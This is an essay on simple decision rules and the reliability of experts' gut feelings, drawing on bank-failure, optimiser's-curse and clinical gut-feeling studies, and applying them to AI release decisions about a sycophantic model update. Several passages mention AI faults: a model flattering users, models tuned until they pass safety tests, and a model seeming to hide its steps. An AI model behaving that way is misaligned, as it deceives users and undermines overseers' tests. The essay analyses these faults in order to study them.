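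They combined four indicators in a "fast-and-frugal tree", a short series of questions that can end at any step:

1. Is the bank's leverage ratio, its core capital divided by its total assets, below about 4.1%? If so, raise a red flag.
2. If not, is the market value of its shares below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, raise a red flag.
3. If not, does it have less than $177 billion of wholesale funding, which comes mainly from other financial institutions and markets? If so, give it a green flag.
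4. If not, are its loans less than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, give it a green flag, and otherwise a red one.

The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7%, so the tree gave it a red flag at once. A regression would have balanced that figure against UBS's strong results on two other indicators and perhaps given a weaker warning. UBS later needed state support. The American bank Wachovia reached the last question and got a green flag, then failed partly because of its subprime mortgages, which none of the tree's questions covered.

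The tree flagged 82% of the banks that failed and 50% of those that survived, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. The leverage question alone flagged 74% of the failures and 35% of the survivors, a ratio of about 2.1. These figures are somewhat too favourable, because the researchers had chosen the cut-offs using the same banks. In a fairer test, they built trees and regressions on a random 70% of the banks and tried them on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. The two methods performed about equally well. Regression did better when both used all four indicators, and the tree generally did better without wholesale funding.

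So the case for the tree rests more on clarity than on accuracy. A supervisor can explain why a bank got a red flag, even to managers who insist the bank is safe. The study gives better evidence for simple inputs. The plain leverage ratio, which counts every asset equally, predicted failure better than the official capital ratio, which weights assets by their supposed risk. It worked less well for American banks, which, unlike most of the others, already had to meet a legal limit on leverage. An indicator can lose some of its value once people have to meet it, and a safety test could lose value in the same way if an AI developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes.

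### The optimiser's curse

Optimising has a further problem, which arises even if every estimate is right on average. Someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate will tend to choose an option whose estimate was too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, illustrate this with three options that are all worth zero. The analyst's estimates are unbiased, with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so on average the analyst expects a gain of 0.85 and gets nothing. This gap grows with the number of options, to about 1.5 with ten and about 2.5 with a hundred.

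Real differences between the options reduce the optimiser's curse, but slowly. If the true values of the three options are one standard error apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 standard errors on average. Smith and Winkler first reported this overestimate as 0.22 because of an error in their simulation, which they corrected in 2007.

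The choice itself may still be correct. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the analyst's mistake is to believe the winner's estimate. But when some estimates are less reliable than others, picking the highest can also mean picking the wrong option. Suppose that similar options have true values averaging 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Option A scores 2.0 on a test with a standard error of 1, while option B scores 1.5 on a test with a standard error of 0.5. Applying Bayes' rule shrinks A's estimate by half, to 1.0, but B's by only a fifth, to 1.2, which makes B the better choice. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian corrections of this kind.

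OpenAI's choice of HH was subject to this curse because it picked HH from many candidates by their test scores, so HH's scores were probably somewhat too high, even if each test was sound. Testing HH again on fresh questions would correct this. OpenAI's A/B tests did provide new data, but they measured what users liked, so they were not much help in judging a model whose fault was pleasing people too readily.

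### When ignoring information pays

*Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty* (Mousavi and Gigerenzer, 2017) argues that a heuristic can be judged good or bad only in relation to a particular environment. Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a good match between heuristic and environment "ecological rationality". Researchers have found some conditions for a good match that one can check beforehand. The idea would be empty if they could identify a match only after seeing which method performed better.

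The amount of data matters most. Early research on tallying, summarised by Gigerenzer and Brighton, found that it did well against regression when there were at most ten past cases per cue, the cues overlapped, and even the best formula could explain no more than about half of the variation. Under these conditions, regression has to estimate many weights and has little information to separate them. More data remove the advantage, as in the earlier example of the sample mean.

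Take-the-best does as well as any weighted formula if each cue carries more weight than all the later ones together, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The later cues then can't change the decision based on the first. Gigerenzer and colleagues found this pattern in only 4 of the 20 data sets. When many cues each carry a little information, stopping at the first one ignores most of it, and tallying is the better simple rule.

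An unstable environment also favours simple rules, because old data may no longer describe it. In the bank researchers' simulations, a complex model for setting capital requirements needed about 20 years of data to reach its target, and the economy may well change in that time. But a simple rule is reliable only while its cue means the same thing. Anthropic's test thresholds, for instance, were little use for ruling out an ability once models had saturated the tests.

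Simple rules can also fail by ignoring well-known differences. The bank researchers simulated an old regulation that required the same 8% of capital against every corporate loan. This was more than enough for safe loans, but for loans with the worst credit ratings, losses exceeded the capital in 30% of simulated years, compared with about 6% under the complex model.

Large organisations have less justification than individuals for relying on such shortcuts. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* points out that they can often pay for more evidence and that they tend to face higher stakes. Choosing the first decent option is sensible when buying an apple but not when buying an orchard. An AI developer should therefore ask whether its data are scarce because nobody could collect more, or only because its release schedule leaves too little time.

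### Models between the rule and the full estimate

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) raised a more basic objection to the idea that ignoring information is an advantage. They showed that take-the-best and tallying are extreme cases of Bayesian inference. A Bayesian regression starts with a prior, a belief about the weights held before seeing the data. If the prior gives every cue equal weight and is so strong that no data can change it, the result is tallying. If the prior has no strength, the result is ordinary regression. A different prior leads to take-the-best. They found that models between the extremes, which start near the simple rule and adjust to the data, could do better than either extreme. On this view, giving weak information less weight is usually better than ignoring it.

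*Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) describes how to build such a model. Ordinary regression chooses the weights *w* that minimise the squared errors on past data. The modified version adds a penalty for moving away from the heuristic's weights:

squared errors + θ × ‖*w* − *w*(heuristic)‖²

At θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the weights move towards those of the simple rule.

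In the earlier example, a compromise between the sample mean and the fixed guess can be more accurate than either. Averaging the two reduces the guess's error of 4 to a bias of 2, which contributes 4 to the squared error, and cuts the sample mean's variance to a quarter, or 25/*n*. With six observations, the total squared error is about 8, roughly half that of either method alone. The compromise beats both methods for any sample of 3 to 18 observations. The guess does better with fewer observations, and the sample mean does better with more.

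Researchers have found much the same with investments. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) reports that Tu and Zhou combined dividing money equally among assets with each of four sophisticated strategies, and that every combination outperformed both the original strategy and equal division. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) explains that a cautious kind of optimisation approaches equal division as the investor's doubt about the model grows without bound. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) finds that moving forecasts towards equal weights is especially valuable over short horizons, where estimation is noisiest, and that optimised weights become more competitive over longer ones.

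These results weaken the case for simple rules when there are enough past cases to choose θ, the degree of compromise. The usual method is to try several values and keep the one that predicts best on data held back for testing. With only five or ten cases, that choice mostly reflects noise, so a simple rule is a reasonable default.

Another objection is that researchers tested these rules where they could look up the right answer, such as city populations, share returns and which banks had failed. Developers have no comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI. This is at least as much of a problem for the complex model, since nobody can fit its weights or check its predictions without outcomes, but it still means that neither method has been properly tested for this use. The lack of outcomes also rules out take-the-best in its usual form, which uses them to rank the cues, but not tallying,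 which requires only that people know which way each cue points.

### A stopping rule for releases

An AI developer deciding on a release usually has even less data than the researchers in these tests. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o but had, by Lambert's estimate, hundreds of signals to consider. When there are more signals than past cases, infinitely many sets of regression weights can fit those cases perfectly, and they will give different predictions for the next release. No one could calculate from such a record how much weight to give a tester's doubt.

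The company could instead agree on a stopping rule beforehand. It might list five warning signs, count a doubt shared by several testers as one of them, and pause the release if any two appear. This rule is tallying with a cut-off. The evidence reasonably supports the equal weights, since tallying performed about as well as regression when data were scarce. It doesn't support any particular cut-off, because all mistakes counted equally in the paired comparisons, whereas a needless pause and a harmful release have very different consequences. A cautious rule can also raise many false alarms. The bank tree caught most of the failures only by flagging half of the survivors too.

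These tests also don't show that testers' doubts about an AI model belong on the list, because every cue in them was a recorded fact, such as rent control or a bank's leverage. A worthless cue makes a tally worse because it counts as much as the good ones. The case for including unease therefore depends on separate evidence that the people who feel it can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

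## When an expert's unexplained unease can be trusted

Some nurses and firefighters correctly sense danger before they can explain it, while many stockbrokers and clinical psychologists feel just as sure of their judgements but perform poorly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain the difference. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, and Klein had studied professionals whose intuitions served them well. They report that they expected to disagree on many issues but found that they mostly agreed.

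### Recognition without awareness

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein adopt a definition of intuition from Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters. In Simon's account, a cue in the situation calls up information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. He and William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which is why a master can think of a good move without searching through all the alternatives. The person need not know which cue prompted the answer, just as a small child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to say how.

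Klein and two colleagues found something similar in the 1980s among commanders of firefighting crews. Under time pressure, most commanders thought of only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. The commander recognises the type of situation, which brings a plausible action to mind, and then imagines carrying it out. If it would work, the crew does it. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or moves on to the next most plausible action. Intuition therefore produces an action that the commander can check by deliberate thought. A tester who feels only that an AI model is off has no such action to check, which makes the feeling harder to use.

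Experts can also feel uneasy because a situation matches nothing they remember. Kahneman and Klein describe physicians who realise that a patient's symptoms match no familiar disease and then search deliberately for the diagnosis. They regard this ability to notice an anomaly as a sign of real expertise. It depends on a thorough knowledge of what is normal. Someone who has talked with many versions of a chatbot may be well placed to notice that a new one is different, but they can't tell from that alone whether the difference is dangerous.

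### The nurses who noticed sick infants

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in neonatal intensive care, which treats very ill or premature newborns. Some of these nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but they could not at first explain how. The researchers interviewed them in detail about particular cases and recovered a range of cues and patterns. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A related project confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and produced a training programme for new staff.

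The study, published in 1993, is good evidence that people can respond to real cues they cannot name. A manager who dismisses unexplained doubts would have dismissed these nurses' doubts too. But like OpenAI's account of HH, the study relies on remembered cases, so it doesn't provide a likelihood ratio for the nurses' unease.

For *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) interviewed 19 nurses about necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that killed 20–40% of the infants who developed it. Each nurse described a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease, and the interviewers then asked for one in which she had suspected it wrongly and one in which she had missed it.

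The early signs, such as a swelling belly, are likely to appear at some point in any baby's stay on the ward, and a nurse can explain away nearly all of them when they occur alone. The experienced nurses compared each sign with what was normal for that baby and looked for clusters. If they saw one or two early digestive signs, they watched the baby more closely. If they saw two or more together with signs of infection, they usually told a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that staff could stop feeding the baby while a doctor investigated. If they saw a late sign, such as a hard belly, they called a doctor immediately.

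Most of this is specific enough to teach, but one of the infection cues on Militello's list is just the "look" of the baby, so even careful interviewing left part of the nurses' knowledge unexplained. Militello does not report how often the hunches were right, or how the cues behind wrong hunches differed from those behind correct ones. She also expected clear differences between the 14 most experienced nurses and the five with one to three years on such wards, but found few. She suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn the skill, though five nurses are a small sample to base that on.

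### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein argue that intuition becomes skilled only under two conditions. The setting must be a high-validity environment, meaning one with stable links between identifiable cues and what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs, and a fire commander soon finds out whether it fell. Public information about a company is almost useless for predicting where its share price will go, because the price would already reflect anything useful. A stockbroker therefore gains little skill at predicting prices from more years of experience.

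High validity is compatible with a lot of uncertainty. A skilled poker player loses many hands but makes better bets than a novice. Similarly, a tester's unease can be informative even if most of their warnings are false alarms, as in the earlier example of 100 updates.

Long-term political forecasting fails the test of validity. Philip Tetlock tracked experts' forecasts for many years and found that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this more to the task than to the experts, since large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast.

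Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked". His example was an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected the people he had worried about, which made his record look excellent.

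An AI company could create a milder version of this problem. If a tester's doubt stops a release, nobody learns whether the model would have caused harm, and the tester may count the episode as a success. If managers overrule the tester and nobody notices any harm, the tester may learn to ignore such doubts, even if the harm was real but slow to appear.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein conclude that sound intuitions feel no different from faulty ones. Kahneman had learned this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching and interviewing a candidate, he felt certain he knew how the person would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of certainty persisted. He later called this the illusion of validity.

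Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, so a few weak observations that support the same conclusion can make someone confident. People also answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Most people who are told that a student could read fluently at four immediately think of a university grade that is about as impressive, although early reading predicts grades only weakly. Similarly, a tester who has to judge whether a model is dangerous might instead judge whether its manner is irritating, and either judgement could produce the same feeling that something is wrong.

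Some experts know how much to trust themselves. In *SciPredict* (2026), specialists predicted the results of experiments in the natural sciences. They were about as accurate as the average AI model tested, but their confidence closely matched how often they were right. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback, tend to recognise the limits of their competence. A company therefore has reason to check how well its testers' confidence has matched their results before deciding how much weight to give it.

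Skill at one task also doesn't guarantee skill at a related one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm among professionals. Auditors can be expert at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Success at the familiar task can make people overconfident at the other. A tester's good record of noticing flattery is not evidence that they can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

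### Where formulas beat experts

The strongest evidence against relying on expert impressions comes from comparisons with simple statistical formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted outcomes such as academic success or violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the professionals had.

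In 2000, William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison of formulas with clinicians across 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in eight, and there was no difference in 65. The formulas had a large lead on tasks that included predicting suicide attempts, job turnover and throat infections.

Much of a formula's advantage comes from consistency. Lewis Goldberg showed this with 29 clinicians who had used 11 personality test scores to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a regression to each clinician's judgements, without using the true diagnoses, and applied it to new patients. These models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model contained only its clinician's habits, but applied them the same way every time.

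Kahneman and Klein interpret these results narrowly. Most of the tasks were noisy, with only weak cues, and formulas are better than people at finding weak cues and using them consistently. The studies did not show clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula had found. Where strong cues exist and feedback is good, people usually learn them. Formulas also do better in very predictable settings, where people make mistakes mainly because their attention lapses.

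A formula can replace judgement only if its designers are confident that they have the right variables, can measure the outcome reliably, and have a body of similar past cases. The benefit must also justify the work of building the formula, and conditions must be unlikely to change and make it obsolete. Most decisions about releasing an AI model fall well short of these requirements, because there are few comparable releases and the models keep changing.

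When past cases are few and conditions are unstable, a tester also cannot learn which feelings to trust, so intuition is not the better guide by default. The tester can still notice something that nobody thought to put on the list.

One solution is to use judgement for the inputs and a formula to combine them. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried this on a problem similar to the one testers face. They tried to predict whether further training on a given dataset would make a model more prone to a fault such as deception or sycophancy. Leading AI models did poorly when simply asked for a probability. Given one case in which the fault emerged and one in which it did not, the best model ranked the pair correctly about 65% of the time, and the worst did no better than chance.

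They then had an AI auditor read the dataset and rate how coherently and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple regression using the two ratings, the fault's base rate and the model's behaviour before the training ranked 80% of such pairs correctly, beating every other method they tried. The judges were AI systems and misbehaviour was measured with multiple-choice questions, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about human testers. It does fit Goldberg's result, because the judgements were more useful as inputs to a formula than as final answers.

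### Applying the conditions to AI staff

Kahneman and Klein did not assess AI developers against their conditions, and participants in the recent forecasting studies were not asked to judge a model they had worked with for weeks. We therefore have to infer, in part, how far to trust AI staff on a given task.

An engineer who watches training runs probably has the best conditions for developing reliable intuitions. Measurements arrive continuously, many faults show up within hours or days, and an engineer at a large developer can see many runs. If someone with that experience is uneasy about a curve, a quick check is well justified even if they can't explain why. But a technically healthy run can still produce a model that flatters its users, and experience with curves is little help in judging that.

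It also doesn't follow that researchers can predict which ideas will work before anyone tries them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 natural language processing researchers to read descriptions of two methods and pick the one that had performed better. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Using only the most accurate researcher on each topic raised this to 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked those researchers using the same 45 pairs, so that figure is too high.

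The result should be read with caution because the selected pairs were difficult, the researchers spent only about nine minutes on each, and 45 pairs are too few to rule out modest skill. The specialists' agreement is also weak evidence of a shared professional sense of what works. The average specialist sided with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would side with their own majority 69% of the time.

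Some of the difficulty may lie in the problems themselves. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models forecast how much a proposed change would improve or worsen a machine-learning system. Forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accounted for 81% of the variation on one problem and 2% on another, which involved classifying leaves. The study did not test people, but its finding looks very much like fractionated expertise within a single field.

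Noticing odd behaviour in conversation meets the conditions fairly well. The cues are visible, a tester can ask an older version the same question and compare the answers, and colleagues can read both. Testers get much weaker feedback about whether the oddity matters. Users complained about OpenAI's HH update almost at once, which gave its testers unusually clear feedback, but a company may never hear about a harm that builds up slowly in private conversations. A tester's feeling that a model has changed therefore deserves more trust than their feeling about how much damage the change will do.

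Testers' unease is a particularly poor guide to gradual change. They need a stable sense of what is normal to notice an anomaly, and those who use each new version daily may get used to its behavior. This might explain why testers apparently missed the problem with GG, the version before HH.

Judging an AI agent's reliability is harder, though it may feel like the same skill. An agent carries out long tasks with little supervision, and its worst failures can be rare or hidden in work that looks finished. If it fails seriously in 2% of tasks, a tester who watches 50 tasks has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no serious failure, and could have a false sense of safety despite that experience. A tester's unease is therefore more informative when it is based on a failure they saw than their comfort is when they haven't seen one.

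Training with feedback may make an expert's unease more reliable. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) tested how well different readers could use a small model's recorded reasoning to predict whether its answers would stay consistent when it ran again. The rank correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is a perfect ordering, was 0.74 for a forecaster trained for this task, and 0.22 and 0.27 for two strong general-purpose models given the same records. The records evidently contained usable cues that the general-purpose models missed. If people are similar, a tester who regularly learns how an agent's later runs turned out should become a better judge than one who only reads transcripts.

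Forecasting a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened meets neither condition, because there are no past cases to supply the pattern and no feedback to correct the forecaster. People do have some ability to predict developments in AI generally. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), human participants answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about AI-related advances correctly, against 52.5% for GPT-4o given the same evidence. Many of those advances had already happened, though participants were told to skip any they recognised. Questions about the next benchmark result also resemble ones that people have seen answered before, while questions about an unprecedented disaster do not.

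So an expert who feels that a model will cause a catastrophe cannot be recognizing the catastrophe itself. The expert may still be recognizing something in the model's current behavior, such as that it seems to be hiding its steps. It is sensible to take that observation seriously and treat the forecast based on it as a separate claim with its own uncertainty.

### When the model changes

Neonatal nurses have an advantage over AI testers because newborn babies do not change much from year to year. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding of the structural supports had suffered unexpected damage. The firefighters were experienced, but with buildings that behaved differently. A new generation of AI models could put testers in the same position.

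The pace of change depends on what one measures. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency in using computing power to match experts' results had doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results had doubled about every 15 months. Over the two years that Militello thought might be enough to train a nurse's eye, the faster rate would mean eight doublings and the slower one fewer than two.

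Some evidence suggests that cues can stay useful from one generation of models to the next. Chen and colleagues fitted their regression on 12 weaker models, then tested it on five stronger ones with training datasets it had not seen, where it achieved its 80% success rate. The regression relied almost entirely on how broadly a dataset encouraged misbehaviour, and the model's behaviour before training was only a weak signal. If this holds for people as well, knowledge of what kinds of training tend to go wrong should stay useful longer than familiarity with how one model behaves.

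Updates to an existing model are also easier to judge than a new model. By April 2025, OpenAI staff who had been there for the past year had seen a year of changes to GPT-4o, so they had a basis for saying that HH was different. With a new model, they would at first have only their experience of its predecessors. Their unease would still be a reason to look closer, but it would be more likely to be a false alarm, since much of what seems odd to them may just be new. Their lack of unease would also be less reassuring, because a new model can fail in ways that the old cues would not reveal.

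## How accurate gut feelings have been in medicine

The neonatal nurses described cases from memory, but other nurses and doctors have recorded, before anyone knew the patient's outcome, whether they felt that something was wrong. Researchers have compared those notes with hospital records for thousands of patients, which makes medicine a good field for estimating the likelihood ratio of a hunch.

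### Six missed infections in Flanders

About 1 in 200 children who see a family doctor with a cough or fever has something serious. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) covers 3,890 acutely ill children who saw a general practitioner or community paediatrician in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, before any test results came back, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of whether the illness was serious, based on the history and examination. The doctor also recorded whether they had an intuitive feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. A panel that did not know these answers later decided which children had spent at least 24 hours in hospital with a serious infection.

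An uneasy AI tester's position is most like that of the clinicians who examined the 3,369 children whose illness did not look serious. Six of those children later went into hospital with a serious infection.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gut feeling that something was wrong** | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| **No such feeling** | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| **Total** | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

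The doctors felt uneasy about 2 of the 6 children who had a serious infection, a sensitivity of 33%, and about 44 of the 3,363 who did not, a false alarm rate of 1.3%. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 25. Overall, a child in this group had about a 1 in 560 chance of a serious infection, but the chance rose to 1 in 23 if the doctor felt uneasy. The feeling was very informative, even though 44 of the 46 alarms were false.

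These figures depend on six children. If the doctors had felt uneasy about only one of them, the ratio would have been about 13, and with three it would have been about 38. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. The researchers counted an answer of "unsure" as a gut feeling. Doctors also referred more of the children they felt uneasy about, so hospital tests may have found infections in them that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Van den Bruel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but point out that gut feeling predicted infection about as well among children who had seemed only mildly ill.

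The odds of a doctor having a gut feeling were about 36 times higher if a parent said that this illness was different from the child's earlier ones. Drowsiness, not laughing, changed breathing, weight loss and convulsions also made the feeling more likely. Together, the recorded features explained only about a third of the variation in which doctors felt uneasy about which children.

Experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than those of their juniors. They were also less frequent, with the odds of having one falling by about 5% for each year since qualifying. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually learn to recognise consciously what triggers the feeling, and then count those triggers as part of the examination. Doctors did not always act on the feeling. Of the 21 children in the whole study who had serious infections, nine were not referred at the first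 visit, although the doctor had felt uneasy about four of them.

### Weaker results in England, Latvia and Spain

A much larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), is less encouraging. It followed 8,394 children with a cough and respiratory infection. The clinicians, mostly general practitioners, felt that something was wrong with 20% of them. Of those children, 1.8% went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the rest. The likelihood ratio calculated from the counts is about 1.9.

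Facts the clinicians had already recorded accounted for most of this modest signal. The odds of admission were 2.5 times higher for children the clinicians felt uneasy about. After the researchers adjusted for age, wheezing, laboured breathing and other recorded facts, the odds were 1.1 times higher, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.89. The sign most closely linked to the feeling was crackling in the lungs, which clinicians can hear through a stethoscope and easily record.

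Turnbull and colleagues also tried a definition closer to the Belgian one, counting only children whose illness the clinician had rated as mild. The odds ratio was 1.26 (interval 0.38 to 4.13), compared with about 38 from the Belgian table. Both figures are based on few serious cases, but chance probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

The English clinicians acted on their feelings, prescribing antibiotics to 82% of the children they felt uneasy about and to 26% of the others. If the antibiotics kept some children out of hospital, correct warnings would look like false alarms. Turnbull and colleagues think this had little effect, because the limited evidence suggests that antibiotics do not prevent admissions for these infections.

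For *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling in recognition of serious bacterial infections* (2019), Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues questioned emergency doctors at a children's hospital in Riga about 162 feverish children before test results were available. Forty-six of the children had serious bacterial infections, and the doctors had felt uneasy about half of these. The likelihood ratio was 3.1, meaning that doctors were 3.1 times as likely to feel uneasy about a child with a serious infection as about one without. The researchers call the feeling "not significantly predictive", but the ratio's confidence interval, 1.9 to 5.1, excludes 1, the value for a feeling with no predictive worth. Their stronger objection is that in 21 of the 23 cases where the feeling was right, the doctor had also recorded a standard danger sign, such as drowsiness or shortness of breath.

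Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues asked 155 general practitioners in Spain about their gut feelings on 1,487 adults with a new complaint (*Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value of General Practitioners' Gut Feelings*, 2022). The doctors felt alarm in 22% of consultations, and this feeling had a likelihood ratio of 2.8 for cancer or another serious disease diagnosed within two months. It remained predictive after adjustment for age, sex, the type and length of the visit, and whether the patient had any symptom associated with cancer. However, the study adjusted for far fewer factors than the English study and left out examination findings. The doctors also ordered more tests for patients who alarmed them, which gave them more chances to find disease. The researchers think that taking part in a study may have made the doctors more suspicious than usual.

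The table compares the four studies. Some of its figures are calculated from the published counts.

| | Patients who aroused unease | Patients with the serious outcome | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Belgium, apparently mild illness** | 1.4% | 0.2% | 33% | 1.3% | 25 | 4% |
| **England, coughs and respiratory infections** | 20% | 0.9% | 38% | 20% | 1.9 | 2% |
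| **Riga, emergency department** | 26% | 28% | 50% | 16% | 3.1 | 55% |
| **Spain, new complaints in adults** | 22% | 4.6% | 59% | 21% | 2.8 | 12% |

Doctors' gut feelings were far more informative in the Belgian study than in the Riga study, even though only 4% of the Belgian alarms were right, compared with more than half of those in Riga. Riga's higher figure reflects its base rate, as more than a quarter of the children in that study had a serious infection. Anyone who judges testers only by how often their warnings are right could easily misjudge whose warnings are more informative.

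A likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 is weak, but not unusually so in medicine. *Signs and symptoms of serious illness in adults with acute abdominal pain* (2024), a systematic review, found that most individual signs have little or no diagnostic value, including some that medical students routinely learn.

*Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) pooled four studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times higher when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling, though results varied widely between studies. The figure covers more than unarticulated unease, because the review also counted doctors' "suspicion" of cancer as a gut feeling, and a doctor who suspects cancer has already named a possible cause.

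### Worried nurses and parents

Hospital nurses see the same patients for hours at a time, so they are more likely than most doctors to notice a change. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (2015), a systematic review, found that nurses often describe being worried before a patient's vital signs change. But most of its evidence was retrospective, and nurses may remember their worry more readily when the patient went on to deteriorate.

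*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Nurses rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and updated the score if it changed. Across 31,159 patient-shifts, a score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. A score of 4 had a ratio of 40.4, but nurses gave it only about a hundred times.

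The nurses' accuracy depends heavily on what counts as a correct warning. A patient's risk of transfer was normally 0.15% a day and rose to 5.8% after a score of 4, so even the most worrying patients usually stayed on the ward. But reviewers who did not know the scores examined 492 possible deteriorations flagged by nurses and judged that in 77% of them the deterioration was real and the patient would have benefited from a doctor's visit. A company's testers would likewise look much less accurate if it counted only public disasters as correct warnings than if it also counted faults that engineers found and fixed.

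These scores do not isolate intuition. The nurses knew their patients' vital signs, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues could not tell how much of the accuracy came from conscious analysis. Their worry may also have contributed to some of the transfers it predicted, because nurses almost always contacted a doctor or other senior clinician when they raised a score.

When a warning brings help that prevents harm, it can look like a false alarm afterward. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (2025) found that patients were 57% less likely to go to intensive care if worry alone had prompted the nurse to call an emergency team. The researchers credit the early help, but many of those patients may never have been in danger, and the figure can't settle which explanation is right.

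The diagnostic value of parents' worry has varied widely by setting. *Patients' gut feelings seem useful in primary care professionals' decision making* (2022) reports that in the Belgian research, a parent's feeling that an illness was different had a likelihood ratio of 14.4. In the Riga emergency department, the ratio was 1.4. Pöyry, Turunen and colleagues studied 2,375 children at a Finnish hospital and found that parental worry had high sensitivity but low specificity (*Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children*, 2026).

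HealthDay's *Parents gut feelings best help doctors detect and treat serious illness* (2026) gives the figures for the Finnish study. Asking parents how worried they were identified 91% of the severely ill children but correctly cleared only 18% of the others. The likelihood ratio is therefore 91/82, or about 1.1, so a parent's worry barely raises the probability that the child is severely ill. HealthDay also reports that nine times out of ten, children were seriously ill if their parents had clear or strong concerns. That claim confuses the share of sick children whose parents worried with the share of worried parents whose children were sick. About a quarter of the children were severely ill, so the second share would be only about 27%.

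### Why the results differ

Some of the variation in accuracy comes from which patients had already been filtered out. Worry is a reason to go to the emergency department, and the Finnish figures imply that about 84% of parents there were worried, so their worry can't do much to distinguish one child from another. Similarly, in one Danish study in the cancer review, every patient had already been referred for investigation, and a gut feeling only about doubled the odds of cancer. Without that study, the pooled odds ratio rose from 4.2 to 5.4 and the remaining three studies agreed closely.

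Doctors also set very different thresholds for saying that something felt wrong. The Belgian doctors reported the feeling in 3% of all the children they saw, and the English clinicians in 20%. A feeling reported that often probably includes many ordinary concerns. The terms can also be unclear. In Riga, doctors found the distinction between "gut feeling" and "clinical impression" so confusing that the researchers dropped the second question. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that it is not always clear what nurses mean by worry.

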